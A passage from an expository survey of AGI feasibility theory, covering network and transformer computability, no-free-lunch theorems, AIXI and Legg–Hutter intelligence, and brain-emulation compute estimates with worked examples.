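The theorem puts no useful limit on N. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 10 pieces for one input but 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, although functions with more structure can need far fewer. The theorem also needs the bounded region, because a finite sum of S-curves cannot exceed some maximum height and so cannot follow x² along the whole number line. It guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, not that training will find them, and it does not show how many examples that would take.

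### Recurrent networks as Turing machines

These networks turn a fixed number of inputs into an output in a single pass, whereas a Turing machine can work on an input of any length for as long as it needs. A recurrent network can also keep working, because it feeds its units' activity back into itself. McCulloch and Pitts had to add a tape to their all-or-nothing neurons to match a Turing machine. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) showed that a recurrent network needs no tape if its units' activity can vary continuously, because one unit can then store a whole tape as a single number. Siegelmann and Sontag's first universal network had fewer than 100,000 units, and the version in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) needs at most 1,058.

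The network splits the tape at the machine's current position and treats each part as a stack of 0s and 1s, with the nearest symbol on top. It stores a stack as a fraction q in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The basic operations are then simple arithmetic:

- To add a symbol b, replace q with q/4 + b/2 + 1/4.
- To read the top symbol, compute 4q − 2, and count anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.
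- To remove the top symbol b, replace q with 4q − 2b − 1.

For q = 13/16, reading gives 1.25, which counts as 1, and removing that symbol leaves 1/4, the code for a single 0.

These networks need unlimited precision. Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a tape of 1,000 symbols needs a unit accurate to 2,000 binary digits. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 26 symbols, and a little noise would erase the symbols deep in the stack. If the connection strengths can be any real numbers, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because the endless digits of one connection could list the answers, but nobody could build such a connection. The theorem shows that the design of recurrent networks does not limit which programs they can run, but real networks have much less memory than the ideal ones.

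### Transformers that write down their steps

Today's language models use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. The model then outputs one more token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when it answers immediately, it goes through the same number of successive stages for a long question as for a short one. If its arithmetic has realistic precision, it can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, whatever the length of the input, using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Working out the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps is probably outside this class. This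 has not been proven, because nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem in P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

A transformer can do more if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) established how much more, and later proofs have extended its results.

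| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Some power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

The written steps serve the same purpose as the notes in Turing's story of the forgetful calculator. Each step records what a simulated Turing machine wrote and which way it moved. To produce the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

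The proofs behind the last two rows originally relied on an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Real transformers use a smoother rule called softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for softmax by having the transformer imitate a machine that uses counters instead of a tape. For arbitrary inputs, the proof relies on giving the transformer information about the distances between tokens. The paper also proves that an idealised learning procedure that favours simpler transformers, given all the inputs up to some length, will find a transformer that is right at every length. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be, and engineers don't use this procedure.

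Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out another idealisation in *Position*. Many proofs let the model's precision, or the amount of text it can take in at once, grow with the problem, so they describe a family of ever larger models. A company deploys one model with fixed limits, and what that model can compute depends on the software that chooses which text it sees. If the software keeps replacing old text with a summary of fixed length, the system has only a fixed memory. Better ways of managing the text can make the system as powerful as a Turing machine.

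Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. In a sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, each extra term changes the answer, but beyond some length the transformer can no longer tell all the sums apart. They also proved that an agent can simulate any Turing machine if it calls fixed-precision transformers repeatedly and has an external memory and a few simple tools.

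They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. A model working as an agent chose one operation at a time and calculated the result, while its tools only fetched and replaced text. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in a single response. On short expressions the agents sometimes did worse, because each extra step could introduce a mistake.

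None of these limits separates transformers from people. A brain also has finite memory and precision, and nobody can add a million numbers in their head. A language model with external memory is in much the same position as Turing's man with paper, pencil and rubber.

### No free lunch

Learning could still be the obstacle. The best-known limits on learning are the "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The idea can be proved in full for a small case with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of inputs, and sixteen possible rules for assigning each pair an output of 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct outputs for 00, 01 and 10, and must predict the output for 11.

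| Outputs for 00, 01, 10 | The rule if 11 gives 0 | The rule if 11 gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | A and B |
| 0, 0, 1 | A and not B | A |
| 0, 1, 0 | B and not A | B |
| 0, 1, 1 | A or B but not both | A or B |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither A nor B | A equals B |
| 1, 0, 1 | not B | A or not B |
| 1, 1, 0 | not A | B or not A |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both | always |

Exactly two rules fit whatever the learner has seen, and they give different answers for 11. Any prediction is right for only one of them, so every learner, whether it uses a sophisticated method or always answers 0, is right for eight of the sixteen rules.

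Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, connect the theorems with an old problem in philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot prove anything about the future. Nelson Goodman later imagined the colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. But the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds examined later, just as the two rules in each row of the table give different answers for 11.

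The result depends on giving all sixteen rules equal weight. If the world contained only the six rules that depend on at most one input (never, always, A, B, not A and not B), a learner that prefers these rules would be right every time. It would be right on only two of the other ten rules, which brings its total back to eight, but those ten rules don't occur in this world.

Giving all rules equal weight is a very strange assumption about the world. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and fewer than one in 2⁵²³ of them has a description shorter than 500 bits. Almost all the rest are long lists of outputs with hardly any pattern. If all of them were equally likely, what people had seen would be no guide to what they hadn't, so people could not learn either. The no-free-lunch result therefore rules out a learner that beats all others in every possible world, but not one that is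 competent at most of what people do in a world with regularities.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

This distinction helps to judge a public argument from December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only think of themselves as general, and gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but called brains "extremely general" and pointed out that people had invented chess.

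In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun cites the no free lunch theorems as proof that there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any learner can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He is right if "completely general" means good at every logically possible task. But the tasks that no learner can handle are mostly patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so we can infer little from their number about how much human work one system could do.

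LeCun's chess example doesn't depend on the theorems. Chess has simple rules and plenty of structure. He explains that people play it badly because they lack the memory to search through enough moves, which is a shortage of resources rather than a mismatch between the learner and the world.

Hassabis also overstated his case. He wrote that a general system's architecture could in theory learn "anything computable" with enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines. But a machine that can run every program may be unable to find the right one. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the program gets every digit wrong, so no single program can learn every computable sequence. Hassabis would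 be right if he meant only that, for each computable pattern, some program can learn it.

The two hardly disagree on whether AGI is possible. LeCun told Manyika that there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain. But he objects to the word "general" and doubts that language models will do it.

That doubt is about inductive bias. LeCun argues that predicting the next token works for text because a model can assign a probability to every token in a finite list, but that the next frame of a video contains far too many unpredictable details for this. He wants systems to learn an abstract description that omits those details and to predict using that description, as physicists use the gas laws to predict pressure without tracking individual molecules. He may be right about video, but the no free lunch theorems cannot settle whether he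 is, because they do not describe the actual world.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI is meaningless unless one specifies which tasks count. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the set of possible tasks, μ the probability of meeting each task, Π the measure of performance and B the budget of time, memory and other resources. To qualify, the system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of skills between tasks and robustness.

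His central theorem is that a system can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. To prove it, he picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and considers two worlds, each containing only one of these tasks. He doesn't check that the system meets conditions such as transfer in the first world, but the general point is plainly true. For example, a brilliant chemist would do badly in a world where the only task was reciting random numbers from memory.

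Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status, but his proof shows less than this. The proof adds a task at which the system fails. If the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the added task must have more than 5% of the total probability. A system that originally succeeded at everything would still meet the condition after any smaller change. Only a system already close to the 5% limit is as fragile as he suggests.

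Majumdar concludes from these results that forecasts of AGI are category errors unless they name a distribution. Forecasts do need a target, but "most cognitive tasks, at the level of a typical person" is already a rough one, which includes reading, planning and ordinary arithmetic and excludes reciting random numbers. Majumdar accepts that people do not satisfy any formal notion of generality either, so a machine could lack generality in his sense and still do everything a person can.

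His last theorem is that no program can decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, but his systems have limited budgets. If the set of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle test the system on every one. In practice, a random sample of tasks gives good evidence, by the same reasoning as Valiant's. A system that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row. This evidence depends on how well the sample represents the tasks the system faces in use, so it weakens if those tasks change, which is called distribution shift.

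### What would make AGI unlearnable

If a computer can reproduce a person's abilities at all, a suitable neural network with enough memory can too, so representation is not the obstacle. Whether people can find that network depends on how well the learner's inductive bias fits the world. Evolution and childhood together produce minds with a suitable bias, so the world has enough structure for general competence to develop. Engineers may still be unable to match that result with the data and computation they have.

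Part of a learner's bias can come from data. Training on a large body of text makes many possible rules unlikely before a model starts its next task, so the model needs fewer examples. Researchers can't derive from the theorems how far this will go, so they have to measure it, for instance through scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. To prove that AGI is unlearnable, a sceptic would have to show that no feasible learner has a bias that fits the tasks people do. The theorem of van Rooij and her colleagues is the best-known attempt to prove something of this kind.

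## AIXI and the mathematical definition of universal intelligence (from 2000)

The no free lunch theorems imply that every learner needs a preference for some rules over others, but they don't identify a good preference. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating patterns as more probable if shorter programs can produce them, a preference meant to suit any world with computable regularities. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added a theory of decision-making to define AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi (ξ), Hutter's symbol for Solomonoff's weighting.

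No computer can run AIXI, so anyone who cites it as evidence that AGI is feasible has to show that what is true of an ideal agent also applies to machines that people could build.

### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

Imagine flipping a coin to write a program for a universal machine, one flip per bit. The chance of producing one particular program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Solomonoff took the probability of a sequence x to be the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

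ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. Each of these programs contributes a positive amount, but short programs dominate because a 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

To predict the next digit, Solomonoff's method drops the programs whose output doesn't match the digits so far and adds up the weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs fit the sequence 0000. One is 5 bits long and prints 0 forever, and the other is 9 bits long and prints four 0s followed by 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. The method handles Goodman's "grue" puzzle in the same way. It favors "green" over "green until a certain date, then blue" because the program for "green" is shorter, at least in an ordinary programming language.

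This method would work extraordinarily well. If the shortest program that prints the true sequence has K bits, the method makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence goes on:

1. That program contributes 2^(−K) to the probability of every beginning of the sequence, so the probability never falls below 2^(−K).
2. The probability of the first n digits is the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each digit in turn.
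3. The method always guesses the likelier digit. When it is wrong, the true digit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves.
4. Starting from 1, the product can halve at most K times without falling below 2^(−K).

If a 1,000-bit program can print the binary digits of π, the method would make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting all of them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a similar guarantee for sequences that involve chance. The method's probabilities converge on the true ones if the true ones are computable.

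No program can carry out Solomonoff's method. The method makes only a finite number of mistakes on any computable sequence, whereas every program that predicts digits gets some computable sequence entirely wrong, which was the difficulty with Hassabis's claim. The obstacle is the halting problem, because nobody can determine in general which programs will print another digit and which will run forever without printing one.

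### From prediction to action

An agent also has to choose what to do. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the action in cycle k as

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · w

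w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- U is a fixed universal machine, and q is a program that represents a possible environment. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards with which that environment responds to the actions a₁ to aₘ.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so w is the total weight of all the environments that would produce one particular history. Environments that contradict the agent's experience drop out.
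- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come in that history.
- Each Σ adds up the possible observations and rewards, and each max selects the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- "arg max" means the action that gives the largest total.

A small example shows how the formula balances earning rewards against learning about the world. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B always gives 0 in a 10-bit environment and always gives 1 in a 12-bit environment. The two environments' weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so if these are the only possibilities, there is a 20% chance that B is the better button.

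With one press left, AIXI chooses A, which gives a reward of 0.5, over B, which has an expected reward of 0.2. With ten presses left, pressing only A would give a total of 5. If the agent tries B first, there is a 20% chance that B gives a reward, in which case the agent can keep pressing it for a total of 10. Otherwise it switches to A and ends with 4.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries B. It does this whenever it has more than four presses left, although it has no built-in rule about exploring.

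### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter used the same weighting to define a measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a version of it that amounts to

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The sum runs over every computable environment ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that environment. V(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward in ν, scaled between 0 and 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. Υ is therefore a weighted average of the agent's success that gives simpler environments more weight.

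No agent has a higher score than AIXI. The proof is short because AIXI's formula maximises exactly the quantity that the score measures. Hutter calls this kind of result optimality by construction. But no agent, including AIXI, can get the highest possible reward in every environment. Hutter's example has two environments. In one, choosing 0 first leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, while choosing 1 first leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the consequences are reversed, so any first action leads permanently to hell in one of the two environments.

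An important difference between acting and predicting is that an agent can make a single mistake it can't recover from. A predictor that guesses wrong still sees the right digit and continues, which is why the number of its mistakes has a limit.

In 2003 Hutter wrote only that he *expected* AIXI to be universally optimal in some stronger sense, and he offered partial results in support. One was that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that this is true of every agent, even one that does nothing, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's.

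### AIXItl and the cost of searching every program

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and estimate the reward that will follow, with a proof that it never overestimates that reward.

1. Once, at the start, AIXItl writes out every string of symbols of a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind.
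2. It keeps the programs that the proofs are about, if they have at most l bits.
3. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The computation per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. For l = 100, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible programs. If each runs for t = 1 million steps, choosing one action takes 1.27 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program has only enough room for about a dozen letters of text, and each additional bit doubles the computation.

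The initial search for proofs takes even more steps, about n² × 2ⁿ for proofs of n bits, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

Hutter concludes that if any program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, in the same time up to an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor". If he is right, a mechanical search could in principle find the program for a mind. But this doesn't show that such a program exists. That needs a separate argument, for example that a computer can simulate a brain. Hutter also points out that AIXItl matches only programs that can justify their actions with a provable estimate of reward. A simulated brain might act very well without any such estimate, and AIXItl would then have no basis for selecting it.

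The theory deliberately separates how much experience an agent needs from how much computation it needs. Suppose AIXI has to read messages encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large prime numbers. A short program can decode them by finding the primes, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn the method. But that program would take too long to run in practice. A proof that AIXI learns something quickly is therefore no evidence that a real machine could.

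### What the 2011 approximation learned

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others published an approximation of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that look only at a limited stretch of recent history. It also used the Monte Carlo method to sample possible futures at random, instead of examining all of them as AIXI does.

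The same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way, and he thought a variant of the program might do it.

The experiment showed that parts of the AIXI method work on small problems without knowledge of each game. It is weak evidence about AGI because the approximation gives up the feature that makes AIXI universal. Its short-memory predictor cannot discover most of the regularities that a general program could represent. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that modern AI mostly developed along other lines.

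### The choice of reference machine

An agent's Legg–Hutter score depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, and agent B does the reverse. In one language, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32. In another language the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights. Agent A therefore scores higher under the first language and agent B under the second.

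| | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Score with lengths 3 and 5 | Score with lengths 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 = 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.041 | 0.1/32 + 0.9/8 = 0.116 |

The agents behave as before, but their ranking reverses. In the theory, choosing the language means choosing the universal machine U, often called the reference machine.

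The choice of universal machine does little harm to prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to K, and hence to the limit on the number of mistakes. Researchers had hoped that something similar would hold for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of reference machine can stop AIXI from acting intelligently. They start with any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, and construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever if it deviates.

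Suppose the agent gives this environment 99% of the weight. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, even if it leads to heaven in every other environment. As long as the agent expects more than that from following the policy, it sticks to it. Because it never deviates, it never sees evidence that hell was not there. More experience doesn't help, since both hypotheses predict everything the agent sees.

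The machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs, so a short translator in that direction does not guarantee that AIXI will perform well. With such a machine, AIXI might correctly predict only every third digit of a sequence and get no more than a third of the rewards, which is fewer than an agent would get by guessing at random.

Several consequences follow for the score:

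- An AIXI that uses one reference machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum on another.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine.
- On some machines there is no smooth scale. If one heaven-or-hell environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Its defenders can fairly reply that these reference machines are artificial, since nobody would choose a programming language whose shortest programs describe worlds that punish all but one way of behaving. But no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one based on how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that his method had no solution. Requiring a natural machine to have short translators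 to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard.

Tor Lattimore designed an agent with added exploration, which lets its average performance eventually approach the best possible, whichever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, the agent must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The score's dependence on a reference machine undermines the idea that mathematics alone can rank minds neutrally. It doesn't count against the possibility of AGI, because researchers can compare machines with people without using the score. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett uses a related dependence to argue more broadly against the idea that software by itself can be intelligent.

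### Later versions of the agent

AIXI has only one kind of goal, maximising a reward that comes from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the definition to a wide class of goals that depend on the agent's whole history. They have to deal with environment programs that stop producing output, which makes the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. A designer can treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what will happen, and the choice may change how the agent acts.

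Another gap is that AIXI cannot treat its own thinking as a process in the world or correctly represent another agent of its kind. It considers only computable environments, but it is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Hutter also noted a practical problem for a robot that starts with no knowledge. It may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and by then it is too late to learn about charging. Animals have reflexes, and often parents, to keep them alive while they learn.

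*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with "universes" that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. When two such agents meet, each must predict the other's predictions about it, which is circular. The paper resolves this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and that may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

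Embedded agents can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two copies of one program must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the world will defect. An embedded agent can treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and cooperate. The theory is more coherent now that universal agents can share a world, but it is no closer to a working machine, because a reflective oracle is also uncomputable.

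AIXI plans with an explicit model of its environment, as did every other agent with a comparable proof of optimality until 2026. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that has no such model. For each possible action, AIQI directly predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. A computable version of AIQI chooses actions without simulating possible futures, while the Monte Carlo program of 2011, as Kim and Lee set it up for Kuhn poker, simulates 200 before each move.

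Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be set up so that its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best it could get from its current situation. They assume that the true pattern of rewards is among the hypotheses it considers. The proof shows that an agent with unlimited experience and a perfect learner doesn't need an explicit model of the world, although LeCun argues that machines need a world model. He could still be right that real machines learn far more efficiently with one, because the proof doesn't limit how long AIQI may take to get that close to the best reward.

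The guarantee covers only what the agent can do "from its current situation", so an agent whose mistakes have left it unable to earn any reward still counts as doing the best it can. Leike and Hutter raised this problem with similar guarantees in 2015. AIQI is weaker than AIXI in another way. If it learns by watching someone who usually fails to complete a long sequence of moves, it will conclude that starting the sequence is a bad idea, even if completing it would bring the largest reward.

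### Pretraining as an approximation of universal prediction

Genewein and colleagues use the theory to argue that current methods might make substantial progress toward general intelligence. They start with how engineers pretrain language models. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, it receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The total penalty on a text is almost exactly the length of the text when compressed using the model's predictions, so training a model to predict also trains it to compress.

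Solomonoff's method is the ideal compressor in this sense. Its total penalty on a sequence is never more than K bits, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the work in an AIXI-like agent can in principle go into its predictor. Genewein and colleagues cite AIQI in support.
2. Training a large enough model to minimise this penalty on varied enough data could in principle approach universal prediction.
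3. Pretraining on text from the internet, which contains traces of an enormous range of tasks, is a limited version of the same process and improves with scale.
4. Adding planning and decision-making to such a predictor would give a general agent.

They infer that current methods may be able to go beyond human-level AGI without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier. They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that serious shortcomings of today's methods may yet appear. They list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as current weaknesses, and leave open how closely existing agents follow the AIXI recipe.

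The second step is the weakest, because it assumes that the model can represent the required programs and that training can find them. Solomonoff's guarantee applies to a sum over all programs, whereas training adjusts one network a little at a time and may settle on something much worse. "In principle" also allows any amount of data and computation. Predicting text also differs from acting, because an agent has to find out what follows from its own moves, while reading about a thousand chess games shows only what other people tried.

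The argument weakens the common objection that predicting the next token is too shallow a task to lead to general intelligence. A perfect predictor of varied enough data would have to use every computable regularity in it, including regularities in how people reason. Experiments are needed to determine how much of these regularities a real model learns.

### A ceiling without a price

Hutter wrote in 2012 that there were no convincing arguments against the feasibility of AGI, and he described AIXI as a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at. The theory gives some support for feasibility in principle, because Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If later rewards count for less, an agent can do this with a table of AIXI's first actions, since what happens afterwards hardly affects the total.

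This helps little in practice because that table would be so large. Suppose that each reward counts for 1% less than the one before and that the environment has only two possible responses to each action. To come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, the table would have to cover 459 steps, with about 10¹³⁸ entries. Nobody could compute or store that many entries.

Genewein and colleagues use the theory to describe a continuum from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI. Nothing in the mathematics makes human ability a natural stopping point, and no machine can score higher than AIXI. But nobody can calculate where people fall on the scale, because the score is uncomputable, and on some reference machines most of the scale is empty. The theory also can't be used to work out how much computation a given gain in intelligence requires. Genewein and colleagues expect the computation needed for each equal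 gain in score to grow very rapidly for brute-force approximations, though cleverer methods might need far less.

They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not give engineers a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison is a little generous, because thermodynamics at least lets an engineer calculate how much work a given amount of fuel can do. Nobody can use AIXI to calculate how much intelligence 10²⁵ operations will produce, or whether human-level ability needs more computation than people can supply. Such estimates have to start from systems that are already intelligent, and brains are the only undisputed examples.

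## Estimates of the computation needed, drawn from brains and evolution (from 2008)

Since 2008, several researchers have estimated what AGI would cost and when people could afford it. They base these figures on estimates of the computation needed to run a brain and the computation that a childhood, or the whole of evolution, needed to produce one. Their models are closer to predictions than the other theories are, but most assume that AGI is feasible in principle.

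### The cost of simulating a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap for copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially like the original. They would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but they would not have to know how the brain produces intelligence.

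The computation needed depends on how small the simulated parts are. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, and for most of them it multiplies the number of items to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. For example, a simulation that follows the voltages inside nerve cells would divide the cells into 10¹⁵ short compartments and update each one 10,000 times a second, using about 1,000 operations per update, which comes to 10²² FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second).

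| What the simulation tracks | Computation needed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of signalling and other small molecules as well | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10²⁶ |
| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ |

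The roadmap's inputs for individual neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, but the difference hardly matters in estimates this rough. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts expected the right level to lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range.

A simulation that uses little computation works only if it can safely ignore finer levels of detail. An engineer can predict what a computer will calculate without tracking every current in its chips, because small variations in current do not turn a 0 into a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small-scale motion too. The evidence about brains is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed, but brains also work well despite considerable internal noise. Sandberg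 and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains have no level at which the finer detail stops mattering.

The roadmap therefore assumes that simulating a brain is feasible. Its listed assumptions include that everything in the brain that affects behaviour is computable, that some level of detail is suitable for simulating it, and that people could build a computer able to run the simulation at that level. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the physical Church–Turing thesis, even if true, would not show that the computation is practical.

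They did answer one objection to the simulation argument, that a simulated brain needs a body and surroundings. They estimated that simulating a body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and that providing convincing input for all the senses would take several times that. Together these would add less than a thousandth to the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed to simulate individual neurons.

Their dates depended on computers getting cheaper at past rates. A machine costing $1 million would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was too optimistic, since the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

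### A fly's brain in software

Computing power has not been the main obstacle so far. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought existing computers could simulate the brain of an ant or a fruit fly, but nobody had a complete wiring diagram of either. The FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which every neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones a real fly needs to start feeding. This is some evidence for scale separation, since the model left out nearly all of the cells' chemistry. But the evidence covers only a few simple behaviours. The model does not learn, and a hungry fly reacts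 to sugar differently from a full one with the same wiring.

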